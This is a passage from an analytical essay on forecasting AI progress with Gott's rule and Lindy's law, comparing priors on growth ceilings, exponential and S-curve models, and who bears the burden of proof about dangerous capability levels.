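The physicist Carlton Caves argued in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that the reasoning is valid only for a visitor who doesn't know the Wall's age. That visitor can reasonably treat every division of the Wall's life into past and future as equally likely. But a forecast in years requires the age, and a visitor who knows it is no longer at a random moment. Their forecast depends on their prior, meaning the probabilities they would have given to each total duration before learning the age. They should rule out every duration shorter than the present age and scale up the remaining probabilities to add to 100%.

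Gott's rule follows only if the prior probability of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T². With this prior, the annual rate at which a trend ends is always one divided by its age in years. The rate is 14% for a seven-year-old trend and falls to 7% if the trend survives to fourteen.

Caves shows how badly Gott's rule can go wrong. The rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. In 1999 Caves listed his colleagues' dogs and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age at the time. He gave Gott odds of two to one, but Gott declined. Caves (2008) reported in *Predicting future duration from present age* that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

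The rule ignores what people know about roughly how long humans and dogs live, and it makes the same mistake with the geyser. Old Faithful in Yellowstone usually erupts about every hour and a half, so a visitor who knows this and reads "ten minutes" on the sign should expect to wait more than an hour.

Caves still recommends the rule for something with no identifiable time scale, which is close to the "true ignorance" that Alexander specifies. They therefore disagree about how often anyone is that ignorant. Caves thinks time scales are easy to identify for most human institutions and creations.

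The known causes of AI's growth make a very early or very late end less likely than Gott's rule implies. The rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 44% chance of lasting more than another nine years, but spending by the four largest investors can't keep growing at its present rate for that long. The rule also gives a 7% chance that the trend ends within six months, which looks too high for growth in computing, since companies have already ordered many of the chips that will arrive more than six months from now.

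Lindy's law also depends on a trend becoming less likely to end the longer it lasts. This is plausible for books, because a book that people still read after a century has shown that its appeal doesn't depend on fashion. But a trend that uses exponentially more money or electricity gets closer to its limits every year, so its chance of ending should rise with age. The law suits the discovery of new ideas better, because nobody knows how many are left.

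### When did the trend begin?

Even someone who accepts the rule has to choose a starting date. Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary choice and says AI has been improving dramatically since at least 2017. These are some of the possibilities:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, reasoning systems | 2 | 50% | 2028 |
| 2019, the scaling era | 7 | 22% | 2033 |
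| 2017, the transformer | 9 | 18% | 2035 |
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 | 11% | 2042 |
| 1890, Kurzweil's first calculators | 136 | 1.4% | 2162 |

The transformer is the neural network design behind today's language models, and deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. The rule gives no way to choose between the rows, and the chance of an end within two years varies across them by a factor of more than thirty.

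There is a good case for the top row. Alexander says the rule predicts how long a mysterious trend will take to change shape, counted from its last change. METR's time horizons changed shape around 2024, when they began to double faster. Counted from then, the trend is two years old, so under the rule it has an even chance of changing shape again by 2028. But the rule doesn't indicate the direction of the change, so growth could speed up again instead of slowing.

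Alexander himself uses several starting dates in a follow-up essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He is responding to people who think that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) must be far away because language models can never become it. If AGI needs an advance as important as the transformer, which is nine years old, Lindy's law gives a median wait of nine years and a 25% chance of three years or less. If it needs one as important as deep learning, the median is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of about five or less. He thinks the real wait would be shorter because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly.

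This is a good reply to someone who infers a long delay merely from the need for a new idea, but it doesn't show that the next idea would be enough. Nobody knows how many advances as important as the transformer AGI needs, and if it needed two, one after the other, the wait would be longer.

### The prior decides the answer

Lindy's law concerns how long growth lasts, whereas a ceiling is a level. With exponential growth, the two need different reasoning.

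Someone might apply Gott's formula directly to the level, by assuming that today's level is equally likely to be any fraction of the ceiling. If today's level is 1, the chance that the ceiling is above m is then 1/m. This is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, and it gives a 0.1% chance of a ceiling above 1,000. The median ceiling is 2, which is about where S-curves fitted before growth slows tend to put it.

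However, an observer who arrives at a random moment during exponential growth isn't equally likely to see every level, and will usually find it far below the ceiling. If something doubles ten times at a steady rate and then stops, it spends nine-tenths of that time below half its final level. The Pareto prior amounts to assuming that growth has a 50% chance of stopping during each doubling, however long the doubling takes.

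Another common way to express ignorance is to treat every order of magnitude as equally likely. Kurzweil's hot one-kilogram computer is 35 orders of magnitude above one H100 chip. If the ceiling is equally likely to lie in any of them, the chance that it is more than 1,000 times the level of one H100 is 32/35, or 91%.

The table compares these priors with others. The row for Lindy's law applies to a seven-year-old trend that doubles every seven months until it stops abruptly. The trend would need another 5.8 years to grow a thousandfold, and Gott's rule gives it a 55% chance of lasting that long.

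| Prior | Ceiling above 10 | Above 1,000 | Above 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto on the level, exponent 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Lindy's law on the duration | 78% | 55% | 38% |
| Even over orders of magnitude, up to 10^6 | 83% | 50% | 0% |
| Even over orders of magnitude, up to 10^12 | 92% | 75% | 50% |
| Even over orders of magnitude, up to 10^35 | 97% | 91% | 83% |

All five rows fit the growth data equally well. Someone who says "we know nothing about the ceiling" can therefore defend either a 0.1% or a 91% chance that growth exceeds a thousandfold, depending on how they represent that ignorance.

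The record gives some reason to reject the Pareto prior. Time horizons have doubled about fourteen times since GPT-2, and someone who adopted that prior in 2019 would have put the chance of this much growth at one in 16,000. Selection explains only part of the discrepancy. Researchers do pay most attention to trends that have kept going, but nobody was following 16,000 comparable measures of AI.

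Rejecting the Pareto prior doesn't establish a very high ceiling. In 2019, a prior spread evenly up to a million times today's level would have given a 59% chance of reaching today's level, compared with 89% for the one that extends to 10^35. That difference is too small to decide between them. Setting the upper end of the range requires other evidence, and physics gives only its maximum possible value.

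Lindy's law gives little support to the strong position, but much more to the modest claim that growth need not stop now. At Kurzweil's sixteen months per doubling, the 116 doublings needed to reach his hot computer would take 155 years. Under Lindy's law, a trend that began in 1890 has a 47% chance of lasting another 155 years, and one that began in 2019 has a 4% chance.

### Must a model of growth include its end?

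People who agree that the ceiling is unknown still disagree about which curve to draw. In one long dispute on an internet forum, the opening poster argued that an exponential is always the wrong model of growth, because all growth eventually uses up something it needs. The poster didn't think the limit was near, and wrote that growth so far looks flat compared with what is possible. The poster objected that forecasters publish half a model and leave readers to assume that the line continues forever. Someone who has woken up every morning so far can predict waking up tomorrow, but a model that leaves out death will eventually fail badly.

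Others replied that every model has a limited range. A physics student calculating the path of a baseball treats gravity as constant, although it weakens with height, because the ball won't go high enough for the difference to matter. A forecaster can likewise extend an exponential for a few years and end the chart there. These critics mainly worried that someone who insists on an S-curve has to choose where to put its midpoint, and usually chooses the present. If growth has reached only 1% of its ceiling, they argued, putting the midpoint at the present is a worse error than leaving out the ceiling.

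To check that, suppose today's level is 1 and the true curve is logistic with a ceiling of 100. One forecaster extends the exponential, and another draws an S-curve with today at its midpoint, which puts the ceiling at 2.

| Doubling times ahead | True level | Exponential | S-curve with today at its middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 91 | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 99.7 | 32,768 | 2.0 |

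After five doubling times, the exponential forecast is about 30% too high and the S-curve forecast is 12 times too low. The exponential misses by the smaller factor for about twelve doubling times. After fifteen, it is more than 300 times too high, while the S-curve is about 50 times too low. If today really were the middle of the curve, the exponential would already be 16 times too high after five doubling times. So the critics of the S-curve are right about short forecasts of a trend that is still far below its ceiling, but they can't use this to show that a trend is still far below its ceiling.

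One participant also pointed out a weakness in the baseball comparison. A ball falls back to the ground, where constant gravity is an excellent approximation, but exponential growth moves steadily away from the range where its model works. An exponential forecast therefore needs an end date and a reason to believe that no limit matters before then.

Most of the dispute disappears if forecasters follow that practice. One participant has bet $250 that the length of tasks AI can complete will grow more slowly than exponentially, for specific reasons unrelated to fitting a sigmoid. A bet backed by such reasons is more useful than an exponential or a sigmoid drawn without any.

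### What a judgement about danger needs

A warning about AI depends on the chance that growth passes a dangerous level, and when, rather than on the exact ceiling. This helps the case for concern, because a sceptic who dismisses the warning has to be confident that growth will stop below that level, and uncertainty about the ceiling is a reason against such confidence. Suppose the dangerous level is 1,000 and someone gives 90% probability to the Pareto prior and 10% to the prior that extends to 10^35. They should still give growth a 9% chance of passing the level, nearly all of it from the prior they consider unlikely. For a dangerous level of 10, the chance is 19%.

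Growth can also continue after a trend breaks. By Alexander's figures, the current trend has a 22% chance of breaking within two years. In that time, a horizon that doubled every seven months would rise from 16 hours to about 170, roughly a month of full-time work. If growth slowed to half that rate after one year, the horizon would still reach 170 hours, but a year later. On these assumptions, the chance that AI never reaches 170 hours is therefore lower than 22%.

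The argument doesn't establish which level is dangerous. Nobody has shown that an AI system able to do month-long software tasks could cause a catastrophe, or that one limited to week-long tasks could not. People who warn about AI have to argue for a level separately, by showing what a system at that level could do and what would stop it. If they choose a level only because the trend will soon reach it, the calculation doesn't support their warning.

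The measured quantity may also not track the danger at all. METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so the curve could pass any chosen number of hours while the dangerous ability lagged behind. The curve could also flatten while the danger grew for other reasons, such as wider use of existing systems or cheaper copies of them.

Runchey's essay *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* raises this problem in response to the dispute over Alexander's argument. Runchey draws on the physicist Didier Sornette, who argues that the largest events in many complex systems come from a different mechanism than ordinary ones, so that a market crash, for example, isn't simply a large version of a normal bad day. If a transformation by AI is like this, nobody can predict it by extending today's curve. Runchey suggests looking instead for signs that the conditions for such a change are forming. This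 is sensible, but nobody has established what those signs are for AI, and the possibility of an unmeasured mechanism is not evidence that one exists.

A precaution is worth taking if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that it prevents it, exceeds its cost. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI passes the chosen level, a 10% chance that it then causes a disaster without the precaution, and a 20% chance that the precaution would prevent that disaster. The precaution then has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster, so it is worth taking if the disaster would cost more than a hundred times as much as the precaution. Growth forecasts provide only the first of these three probabilities. Halving any of the three would have the same effect on the result, and there is much less evidence for the other two.

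### Who has to make the case?

Alexander places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some frightening level. If they have a model of AI progress, they should say what it assumes about data centres and algorithms, and where earlier models went wrong. If they have no model, they should explain why they don't use Lindy's law.

This is a fair demand on someone who makes that claim. "All exponentials eventually become S-curves" doesn't meet that demand, because the slogan is equally true of a curve that flattens far above the dangerous level. But a sceptic can answer the second half of the demand with Caves's objection, since Lindy's law is itself a prior, not a neutral starting point that others must disprove, and it applies only when no time scale is known.

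Alexander's side also bears the burden of proof when it makes a comparable claim. Someone who says that AI will reach a given level by 2030 needs evidence that growth will last until then, and "you can't prove it will stop" isn't evidence. A sceptic who says only that the forecast is unproven has less to prove than one who says it is false.

Decisions are different because doing nothing is also a choice. If a disaster would be irreversible and a precaution would do little harm, it makes sense to act without proof that growth will continue. The more harm a precaution would do, the better the evidence for it needs to be. A small chance that growth goes high enough to cause a disaster could justify requiring reports of dangerous incidents, but stopping AI development for ten years would need a much stronger case, because people would lose whatever benefits AI would have brought in that time.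 Without this standard, people could justify any precaution, however harmful, by pointing to a growing quantity and imagining a disaster.

Both sides could make their claims easier to judge by saying in advance what would prove them wrong. Runchey complains that METR's exponential has no stated point of failure, and offers as an alternative a formula that Sornette developed for financial bubbles. In simplified form, applied to time horizons, it is

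log(horizon) = A + B(tc − t)^m + oscillations

where t is the date, tc is the date at which the present pattern must break, and A, B and m are constants. If m is 1 and there are no oscillations, this is ordinary exponential growth. If m is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up towards tc, with pauses and spurts that come closer and closer together. A forecaster who fits this curve commits to a range of dates for the break, and has failed if the range passes without one. Runchey hasn't fitted it, because METR's series is too short to estimate seven parameters. A formula that can fail clearly also isn't more likely to be right for that reason, and this one tests for a sudden change, not for a ceiling.

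A forecast of plain exponential growth can have a failure condition too. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, 16 hours in April 2026 becomes about 170 hours by April 2028. At half that growth rate, it becomes about 50 hours. Someone who expects the trend to continue could agree now that a reliable estimate below 50 hours on that date would count against them. A sceptic who expects an early plateau could agree that a reliable estimate above 170 hours would count against them. Measuring either horizon would require many more very long tasks than METR's time-horizon tests had in early 2026.
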